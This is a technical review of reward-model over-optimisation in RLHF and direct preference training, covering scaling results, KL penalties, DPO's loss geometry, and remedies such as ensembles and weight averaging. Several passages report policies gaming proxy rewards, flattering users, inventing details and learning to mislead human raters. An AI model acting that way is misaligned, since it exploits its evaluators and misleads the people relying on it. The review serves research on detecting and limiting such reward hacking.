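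A simple test of a proxy may not show how well it will withstand optimisation. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would withstand it equally well, whatever their size, and found weak evidence for this. But a later result is a reason not to rely on such tests. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, then used these judges to train story-writing policies. One judge matched the gold model's labels on 79.2% of test pairs partway through its training and on 82.3% by the end, yet the earlier version produced the better policy according to the gold model. The test pairs were human-written stories, and a judge's accuracy on those may not carry over to the stories a policy writes after training against it.

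### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one over-optimised the reward model sooner. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. The pattern held with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

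Later work supports the smaller gain. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), the average improvement from training against a 32-billion-parameter reward model shrank from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters.

The timing of the peak is less settled. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of four sizes against a 4-billion-parameter judge. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. The two smaller policies were still near their best when measurements ended at about step 460. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies earned higher gold ratings and showed no such early decline. The two studies are hard to compare because Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL divergence and Raychev and colleagues by training step. However,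 Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes in 2022, which is weak evidence that larger policies are no more prone to over-optimisation.

### The choice of optimiser and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so it both improves and over-optimises more slowly as divergence grows. With the invented coefficients above, best-of-n has a gold score of 0.96 at 4 nats and reinforcement learning has 0.69. At 25 nats, the best-of-n formula gives zero, while reinforcement learning is at 1.04 and still improving. Reaching 25 nats with best-of-n would take about 200 billion samples per prompt.

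Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the previous one produced, and without a penalty the divergence from the initial policy grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods look much more alike when Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against the proxy score. In that plot, reinforcement learning at first gets less gold reward than best-of-n for the same proxy reward, but later peaks at a higher gold score.

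Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the divergence levelled off earlier, but the gold score at any given divergence did not change. Stopping an unpenalised run early, at the divergence where the penalised run ended, would therefore have given about the same gold score. The penalty did raise the proxy score at each divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

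This finding may not hold in general, since Gao and colleagues saw signs that it depends heavily on training settings. PPO's built-in limit on each update also slows the drift from the initial policy. This seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

More recently, Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning for 600 steps with a modest KL penalty, and the gold score levelled off instead of falling. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain did not appear in the gold score, but the gold score had dropped by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. They attribute the plateau to the penalty. Their direct evidence is one exploratory run with a weaker penalty, in which the gold score fell by 0.067, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties. That fall is within the range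 they saw with the standard penalty, so the explanation remains tentative.

Behaviour can also change substantially while the gold curve stays flat. Wang, Du and colleagues asked their policies about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. Policies trained against a proxy built on Qwen, a family of open models, invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before this training. Policies trained against a proxy built on Llama, another open family, did so in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they also left 67% and 98% of neutral factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Both proxies had learned from the same preference data, and neither could check facts. The Qwen-based proxy gave higher scores to confident specifics, and the Llama-based one to displays of diligence.

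### How the peak grows with data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one in September 2026, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts taken from real users. The answers were paired to give 300 comparisons per prompt, and the proxies trained on anywhere from 600 comparisons to all 300,000.

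For the test, the same Qwen model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Aouad and colleagues applied best-of-n with each proxy for values of n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats) and recorded the highest average gold gain. They fitted this peak gain as a + b·f(M), where M is the number of comparisons, using four choices of f. Their theory predicts f(M) = √(log M). The table gives each fit's R², the share of variation in the peaks that it accounts for, in four of their ten settings.

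| Proxy size | Labels | Optimiser | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | noiseless | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | noiseless | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it provides much weaker evidence for choosing between log M and √log M. The better fit is √log M in eight of the ten settings and log M in the other two, both of which use the smallest proxy and noisy labels. Statistical tests favour √log M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels but show no significant difference for the smallest proxy.

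The two formulas are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M departs from a straight line in log M by only about 4% of its total rise. They would differ more for a much larger dataset. From 300,000 to 30 million comparisons, the log M fit predicts a further gain equal to 74% of the rise between 600 and 300,000, while the √log M fit predicts 59%.

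The law held under several changes, including noisy labels. To make these, Aouad and colleagues drew each winner at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of the labels. The law also held even though the gold scores did not follow the normal distribution that the theory assumes. On all four prompts the team examined, the scores had a longer tail on the low side.

But these experiments did not train a policy. As the alternative to best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues reweighted the 8,192 sampled answers using the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, then averaged the gold scores. Reweighting can only choose among answers that the original model already wrote. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from that model, and Wang, Du and colleagues saw policies develop new behaviours under it. With the Qwen-based proxy and a policy from the same family,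 formatting such as bullet points accounted for 35% of the unconfirmed reward after reinforcement learning and none of it under best-of-n.

Two features of the design affect how a developer can use the law. First, the peak is the best result over all values of n, as scored by the gold model. A developer does not have the gold model, so the peak describes what perfect stopping would achieve. Second, Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, while keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the variety of prompts, and a developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

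### What a simulated judge cannot show

In all these experiments, the proxy learns from the gold model's labels, and the gold model then scores the policy. The experiments therefore measure the damage from learning those labels imperfectly. They leave out a second source of over-optimisation, the difference between the labels and what people actually want, because that difference is zero by definition in a simulation. Gao and colleagues name this as the main omission.

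InstructGPT's training labels could differ from what users and OpenAI wanted. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the labellers had not written the users' prompts and had to guess what the users meant. OpenAI also put helpfulness first during training, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, since "this is what we really care about". A model that matched the training labels perfectly would therefore still have had the wrong priorities. In 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had already warned that testing a model with the labellers who trained it is "perilous", because success shows only that the model has fitted their ratings.

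Flattery is a possible example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats the tendency to agree with the user as a feature of human preferences, not a fault in the reward model. If raters reward agreement, a gold model trained on their choices will too, and a policy that learns to flatter will appear to improve. The size of the problem is uncertain. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred answers in three public datasets were on average only somewhat more validating than the rejected ones, often in cases where agreement was appropriate. A gold model can also penalise some of this behaviour. With the gold models that Wang, Du and colleagues used, answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion scored 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than answers that did not.

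Studying the missing gap between human approval and correctness directly requires tasks with known answers and human raters who can be fooled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used reading comprehension and programming. After PPO, the share of answers that raters working under time limits accepted as correct rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that was correct hardly changed. A gold model that copied those raters would have recorded clear progress. However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traced much of the result to bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they no longer found the effect. Raters do make mistakes, so the gap is real, but this study does not establish that ordinary preference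 training widens it.

Gold models also make mistakes. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group 69.6% of the time. Gao and colleagues print the answers that one proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned a remark about potholes damaging vehicles, but its gold score was 0.55, so it appears as an improvement on the gold curve. Even the best English reward model in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) was right on only 73.7% of the pairs in JudgeBench and 79.9% of those in RM-Bench, two standard tests.

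A judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still give misleading results. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter policies on preferences from three sources: human raters, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated raters with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. The policies' win rates rose and then fell with the human raters and the noisy pool, but never fell with the single GPT-4 prompt. That prompt also made best-of-1,024 look much better than PPO, a ranking that the human results contradicted. It agreed with the majority of human raters 65% of the time, about as often as another human rater did (66%), but it was far more consistent than people are. The paper suggests that inconsistent labels may produce a worse reward model, which a policy can exploit. Inconsistency cannot be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues found a decline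 with perfectly consistent labels, but a simulation that leaves it out may put the peak too late.

If the gold model and the proxy come from the same family, they may share blind spots, which the policy can exploit without lowering its gold score. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 and list correlation between reward models among the reasons their results might not transfer. Raychev and colleagues built all their models from Qwen3. Their gold model learned from Reddit votes on stories and matched those votes 79% of the time. It rated one policy highly even though 94% of that policy's stories opened with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect repetition across prompts. When a different, larger Qwen3 model compared policies trained by the two types of judge, the type that the gold model had favoured won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

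## Over-optimisation in direct preference training

Policies trained with DPO improve at first and then get worse, like the policies in the experiments described so far. Those policies exploit the errors of a separate reward model, which DPO does not have. In its usual offline form, DPO also generates no answers during training, so it resembles ordinary supervised learning, where the main danger is overfitting. However, DPO policies often start to get worse before they have seen every preference pair once.

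### The implicit reward

DPO's implicit reward for an answer is β log(π / π₀), so an answer that has become more likely since training began has a positive reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the policy is always the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective for its own implicit reward. Fitting the reward and optimising the policy are therefore the same step, so an error in the implicit reward immediately changes how often the policy gives the affected answers. With a separate reward model, such an error would do no harm until a policy found those answers.

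Several methods share this design and differ only in the loss they apply to the margin m, which is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's:

- DPO: −log σ(m)
- Identity preference optimisation (IPO): (m − 1)²
- Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC): max(0, 1 − m)

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin m grows. Its slope shrinks from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.27 at m = 1 and 0.02 at m = 4, but never reaches zero, so training always widens the margin. SLiC stops widening it at 1. IPO penalises any margin above 1, which keeps the margin from growing without limit and so reduces overfitting to the preference data, according to *Suan* (2026). At β = 0.01, however, even a margin of 1 requires a gap of 100 nats between the two answers' log ratios.

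### Win rates rise and then fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested all three losses on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with seven values of β, for one epoch (one pass through the data). GPT-4 then compared the policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset, and the policy's win rate served as the measure of true quality.

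For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Most runs with a small β, which constrains the policy only loosely, did best after a quarter of the epoch. Training on the remaining data increased the divergence and lowered the win rate. With 256 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between runs mean little. The overall rise and fall is better supported because it recurs across losses and model sizes. DPO and SLiC also produced it with Gemma2-2b, a model from another family, on a dataset of dialogues.

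IPO was less prone to the decline and ended at lower divergence for the same β. With the largest model, IPO's win rate hardly fell.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also describes these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, the general form they used for best-of-n, fits about equally well. The data therefore confirm a peak but don't determine how steeply quality falls beyond it.

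### Length and accuracy

The policies may simply have learned to write longer summaries. Length regularisation discourages this by subtracting α points of reward per token from the objective. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this penalty adds α times the difference in length to the margin. When the preferred answer is longer, this term accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from the pair.

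Rafailov and colleagues applied this regularisation to the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The regularised policy won more often after correction for length, but its win rate still rose and then fell, and at low divergence it was below that of ordinary DPO. They suggest that regularisation may even worsen over-optimisation. They also found that length alone predicted the log ratio behind the implicit reward most accurately in policies that had stayed close to the reference policy. Length is therefore unlikely to explain a decline that appears at high divergence.

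The usual training statistics did not show the decline either. In DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking held-out pairs had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss was no better at predicting the win rate.

*Ultra-DPO* found the same separation in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, trained on dialogues and judged by GPT-5.2. As KL divergence increased, accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, while the win rate against the reference policy peaked and then fell. The held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so they don't test the implicit reward on answers the policy now writes. On pairs of the current policy's own answers, the implicit reward matched GPT-5.2's judgements 60.3% of the time after a fifth of an epoch and 54.6% by the end. Part of that drop may occur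 because a trained policy's answers are more alike and so harder to rank.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

The preference pairs constrain the policy much less than they seem to, because the loss depends only on differences in log probability between compared answers. If the log probability of every compared answer to a prompt falls by the same amount, the loss does not change. Since probabilities must sum to one, the lost probability has to go to answers that are not in the dataset.

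Rafailov and colleagues express this with a matrix that has one row for each preference pair and one column for each possible combination of prompt and answer. Each row contains +1 for the preferred answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 elsewhere. If the matrix maps a change in the log probabilities to zero, that change is in the matrix's null space and leaves the loss unchanged. Because there are far more possible answers than pairs, the null space is very large.

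Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, all equally likely under the reference policy. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. DPO's loss for the two pairs is

−log σ(m) − log σ(−m),

which is lowest at m = 0. Every policy that gives A and B equal probability achieves this minimum. One such policy splits its answers evenly between A and B, while another gives A and B 0.1% each and C 99.8%. The loss is 1.39 in both cases, and C's share can come as close to 100% as one likes.

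Rafailov and colleagues present contradictory preferences as meeting a condition of their proof, but the problem does not depend on them. The contradiction is needed here only to give DPO's loss a minimum, since with a single pair the loss keeps falling as the margin widens. IPO's loss has a minimum even with one pair. If A is preferred to B and β = 1, a policy can reach that minimum by giving A 73% probability and B 27%, or by giving A 7.3%, B 2.7% and C 90%. IPO's limit on the margin therefore doesn't keep probability on the answers people have judged.

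A separate reward model also learns only from differences and may overrate C. But PPO samples from the current policy, so once C becomes common, the KL penalty applies to it directly. Offline DPO never samples C. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that while the policy is close to the reference policy, DPO's loss is approximately a term that rewards larger margins plus a term that penalises their square. The squared term acts like a KL penalty, the restraint β is supposed to provide, if the answers come from the current policy, but not if they come from a fixed dataset. In an example with four possible answers, the squared term's gradient closely matched that of a true KL penalty when β was large. At small β, the two gradients no longer matched and could even point in opposing directions.

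The null-space argument shows that the loss allows probability to move to unseen answers, but not that training will move it there. To test whether this happens in a neural network, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose one of three actions three times in a row, which gives 27 possible sequences. The network first learned from three example sequences and then from a single preference between two of them. Under all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data, typically to a few of them. Repeated DPO runs distributed this probability differently, as expected if the loss has no unique solution.

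*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports a related effect in language models, where DPO sharply lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected answers, including those in test data. For example, if β = 0.1 and the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 10 nats while that of the rejected answer falls by 20, the margin rises from 0 to 1. The loss then falls from 0.69 to 0.31, even though the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times less likely.

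A fall in the probability of preferred answers is not always harmful. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning. The catastrophic kind can occur even when training on one prompt with single-token answers. Some loss is also unavoidable. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers, so those answers resemble its own samples. Their average log ratio is then roughly −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is never positive. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this quantity, they again found a rise followed by a fall. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and Locatelli, 2024) found that slightly lower likelihoods tend to make answers more diverse and help the model with unfamiliar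 prompts.

Malformed output is a clearer sign of harm. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), policies trained with DPO at low β often failed to follow the required output format on unfamiliar test prompts. Policies trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt, followed the format every time, even without a KL penalty. GRPO samples from the current policy, so its training can correct malformed answers as soon as they appear.

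### Why smaller models over-optimise sooner

In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the 1-billion-parameter policies reached much higher KL divergence than the larger ones under the same settings, and their win rates began to fall almost immediately. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policy size hardly affected the peak when both policies trained against the same separate reward model.

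The most likely explanation is that a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so making the policy smaller weakens the reward model too. Gao and colleagues instead changed the policy's size and kept the reward model fixed. When they varied the size of the reward model, smaller ones produced lower peaks and an earlier decline under reinforcement learning. A small DPO policy should therefore over-optimise sooner even if policy size has no effect of its own. The length measurements support this explanation, since a small model seems to learn a cruder reward: length predicted the log ratios much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones.

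Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence, while Rafailov and colleagues used the same β values and learning rate for all model sizes, so their small models may have declined sooner partly because they drifted faster. Rafailov and colleagues also trained on human labels and evaluated with GPT-4, whereas Gao and colleagues used one gold model for both. If small models are worse at learning from inconsistent human labels, a simulation with perfectly consistent labels would not show it. Training PPO policies against reward models of their own size, and evaluating them all with the same judge, would show how much of the size effect comes from the reward.

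### Newer models and proposed remedies

The decline also appears in newer models, but its size depends heavily on tuning. In *Ultra-DPO*, the best DPO run fell only from 84.7% to 84.4%, well within the sampling error for 1,000 prompts. GRPO showed no decline over the range measured, but ended lower, at 81.6%. A method that over-optimises can still give the better policy if developers choose β well and stop in time. Tuning also removes most of IPO's advantage. On the dialogue data, IPO averaged 84.5% and DPO 84.3%. On another dataset, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO was ahead by one point.

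One family of remedies changes the penalty. Huang and colleagues argue that KL divergence is too weak even when training enforces it exactly. In one example, the reference policy gives a 50% probability to a safe answer with a true reward of 0.5. It gives 5% each to two rare answers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and the remaining 40% to a worthless answer. If the dataset contains neither rare answer, it provides no evidence about which is good, and the learned reward may swap their values. If it does, the exact KL-penalised solution at β = 0.1 gives the bad rare answer a probability of 94%, and the average true reward drops from 0.30 under the reference policy to 0.03.

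Their method, χPO, replaces the log ratio in DPO's loss with the ratio plus its logarithm, which adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. One extra point of reward at β = 0.1 then raises an answer's probability ratio from 1 to about 9, not to 22,000. In the example above, the bad rare answer gets 26% and the average true reward rises to 0.36. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using GPT-4o as the judge:

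| β | Epochs | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

χPO is far more tolerant of bad settings, but its best result is no better than DPO's once sampling error is taken into account. It also lost 8 points after four epochs at β = 0.05. Huang and colleagues describe it as provably robust, but their theorem limits how far the policy can fall short of one that the data covers well. It does not rule out a decline.

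Nguyen and colleagues tested several remedies on Llama-3.2-3B, using a gold reward model to label the summaries and judge the results. At β = 0.01, neither length regularisation nor an additional SFT loss, which raises the probability of the preferred answers, prevented win rates from declining. Huang and colleagues had already proved that adding an SFT loss can fail. Win rates under these two methods peaked after 30–40% of the first epoch, while χPO avoided the decline.

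Nguyen and colleagues' own method did too. It multiplies each pair's loss by the two answers' probability ratios, π/π₀, up to a cap. The weights are meant to make a fixed dataset stand in for fresh samples. They also slow training, because a pair's weight shrinks as its answers lose probability. If each answer's log-probability has fallen by 2 nats, the weight is e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. In the experiments, the policy stopped drifting at about 30 nats. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping, and like early stopping it provides no new information about unseen answers.

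Remedies can also make ordinary runs worse. At the more typical β = 0.05, with GPT-4 judging dialogues, plain DPO beat the dataset's preferred answers in 71% of comparisons. The win rate was 74% with the weighted loss, 67% with either the SFT loss or χPO, and 58% with length regularisation. Length regularisation ranked above plain DPO when a reward model was the judge, so at least that ranking depends on the judge. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that earlier remedies typically perform worse than DPO. It proposes restricting how training can change the network's weights, to prevent the overlong, repetitive text that it associates with over-optimisation.

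*Ultra-DPO* instead adds answers sampled from the current policy. It keeps the ordinary DPO loss on human preferences and adds a small reinforcement-learning term that uses the policy's own implicit reward, so it needs no separate reward model. This raised the win rate on dialogues to 87.8%, using about one and a half times as much compute as DPO. But the implicit reward is only a weak guide to the policy's own answers, and the method works only if the added term is constrained. When its KL penalty was close to zero, the divergence rose sharply and the win rate fell.

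## Trials of methods meant to limit over-optimisation

DPO lets developers change little besides the loss and the data, but with a separate reward model they can also combine several reward models, train a more reliable one, or limit how the policy optimises the score. Researchers report better final policies from trials of each approach. These methods may have raised the highest true reward that training can reach, or they may only have delayed the decline. A delay is still useful because it makes the choice of stopping point less critical, but stopping at the ideal point without the method would produce an equally good policy.

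### Several reward models at once

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Its members usually learn from the same data and differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

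- mean: the average score
- worst case: the lowest score
- uncertainty-weighted: the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores

The following invented example has three reward models, three answers to one prompt, and λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
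| Overrated by one model | 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Overrated by all | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

With only the first two answers available, the mean selects the wrong one because model 1's large error outweighs two sensible scores. The other two rules select the sound answer. When the third answer is added, all three rules select it. The models give it similarly high scores, so the variance is almost zero and the lowest score, which the worst-case rule uses, is still high.

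The worst-case rule also requires the models to use the same scale, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not guarantee. If models 2 and 3 each added 10 points to their scores here, their rankings would not change, but model 1 would always give the lowest score, so the rule would select the answer that model 1 overrates. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding to the loss a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

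Coste and colleagues tested the three rules using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated judge. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and each ensemble had five members, most often with 44 million parameters each. The team also repeated the experiment with a quarter of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement between human raters. Under best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles scored up to about 30% higher than single reward models with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The true reward declined under the mean rule with noisy labels, but never under the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rules.

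These percentages compare scores at the largest n, so they combine any rise in the peak score with the decline that the ensemble avoided. The PPO results are more informative. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, they prevented it with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then reached a much lower true reward. An ensemble can therefore allow more useful optimisation than a strong penalty, at least with this judge and one family of policies.

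How much an ensemble can help depends on how far its members' errors are independent. If each error has variance τ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average of k scores has variance

τ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.2τ² if their errors are independent, but only to 0.6τ² if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, the variance cannot fall below 0.5τ², however many models are averaged.

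Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved a corresponding result for the trained policy. As the number of reward models k grows, the true reward from optimising their average approaches a limit at a rate of 1/√k. The limit is the true reward from optimising the average of all the reward models the training procedure could produce. The trained policy therefore approaches the ideal policy if that average equals the true reward, but inherits any bias the average contains. The theorem does not show how many models are enough, because its error bound contains a constant whose worst-case value is about 5 billion for scores between −1 and 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.1.

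Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models share the same errors. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test pairs. At 3 billion parameters, the Reddit summary that a reward model scored highest among 64 candidates beat an average summary by 2.2 points on that model's own scale. The gain was 2.0 points when scored by reward models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed, and 1.7 when scored by those with different pretraining. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore revealed about half as much exaggeration as changing the pretraining.

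Ensembles whose members had different pretraining also led to better answers. Under best-of-64, the summaries they selected beat the SFT model's 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. A larger T5 reward model judged the comparisons.

Eisenstein and colleagues used PPO to train policies at five strengths of KL penalty, each for a fixed number of steps. The table gives the same judge's best score at any strength, then its score at the weakest penalty. Together, these scores help to show whether a method raises the peak or reduces the decline. The ensembles shown use the mean.

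| Size of each reward model | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.40, −1.78 | −0.39, −1.31 | −0.34, −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51, 1.43 | 1.66, 1.56 | 2.04, 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.73, 1.73 | 2.36, 2.36 | 2.37, 2.37 |

Ensembles of the smallest reward models hardly raised the best score but made the collapse much less severe. Ensembles of larger models raised the best score by up to 0.6 points. Different pretraining mattered most for the middle-sized models and made no real difference for the largest.

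The judge was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM-2 as a judge, a language model that was not trained on the preference data. The ensembles still did better under PaLM-2, but there were more cases in which the win rate fell as KL divergence grew.

Some faults appeared in every reward model in an ensemble. In dialogue, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims contains fewer mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully about answers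 close to the training examples, but all extrapolate in the same wrong direction further away.

Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion partly because they used a simulated judge, which leaves out any systematic difference between the labels and the true reward. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences. Their raters slightly favoured longer summaries and copied text, and training greatly amplified both preferences.

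A later comparison was less favourable to ensembles. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compared a single reward model with an uncertainty-weighted ensemble of three smaller ones that had roughly the same total size. On AlpacaFarm, the instruction dataset that Coste and colleagues had used, policies trained with the ensemble had higher win rates, at 38% against 27% with one model and 47% against 42% with another. On Reddit summaries, they did worse in all four settings, including 6% against 21% with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Using larger reward models in the ensemble did not help in that case, so their smaller size cannot fully explain the poor result.

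Running several reward models also takes more memory and computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single network with three output layers, which uses less of both. In a simulation with OPT models, it reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models. However, the proxy and gold reward models came from the same family, so they may share some errors.

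In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model, using different settings, data orders and starting checkpoints, then averaged each weight across them. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. Averaging weights would normally ruin a neural network, but it works here because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network stay close enough that weights between theirs also perform well.

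On summarisation, a policy trained against a weight-averaged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. As the number of averaged models increased from two to six to ten, the policy's scores from a separate judge peaked higher and collapsed later. Weight averaging therefore appears to raise the peak as well as delay the decline, though the evidence comes from one type of task.

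Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging the runs' weights keeps what the runs have in common and discards the mislabelled examples that each run memorised in its own way. By the same reasoning, averaging would also keep a preference for long answers if every run had learned it. Separately pretrained models were the most diverse in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, but the method cannot use them because their weights cannot be averaged.

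### A more reliable reward model

Some researchers try to remove the errors from a single reward model. A reward model usually scores an answer by multiplying a hidden state, the network's numerical representation of the prompt and answer, by a fixed set of output weights. Training can therefore widen the score gap between a preferred and a rejected answer just by making the hidden states larger. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) identify excessive variation in hidden-state size as the main reason reward models fail on unfamiliar answers.

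Hong and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the sum of the scores in each training batch towards zero. It resembles the term that Eisenstein and colleagues used to put their reward models on a common scale. The penalty can limit extreme scores only indirectly, because a batch with scores of +10 and −10 also sums to zero, but Hong and colleagues report that it does limit them.

One trial tested a penalty meant to limit over-optimisation in reward models. The tests covered familiar prompts and answers, new prompts, answers from new language models, and new prompts combined with answers from new models. The penalty improved results in all four tests, and accuracy on complex preference tasks rose by more than 5%. Over-optimisation here means that a reward model improves on familiar data but gets worse on unfamiliar data, which is closer to overfitting.

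They also trained policies with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers sampled for the same prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the penalty shortened answers by 40% and raised the win rate by 7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark judged by a language model. Longer answers therefore cannot explain the improvement. But a win rate at the end of training cannot show whether the policy reached a higher peak or started to decline later.

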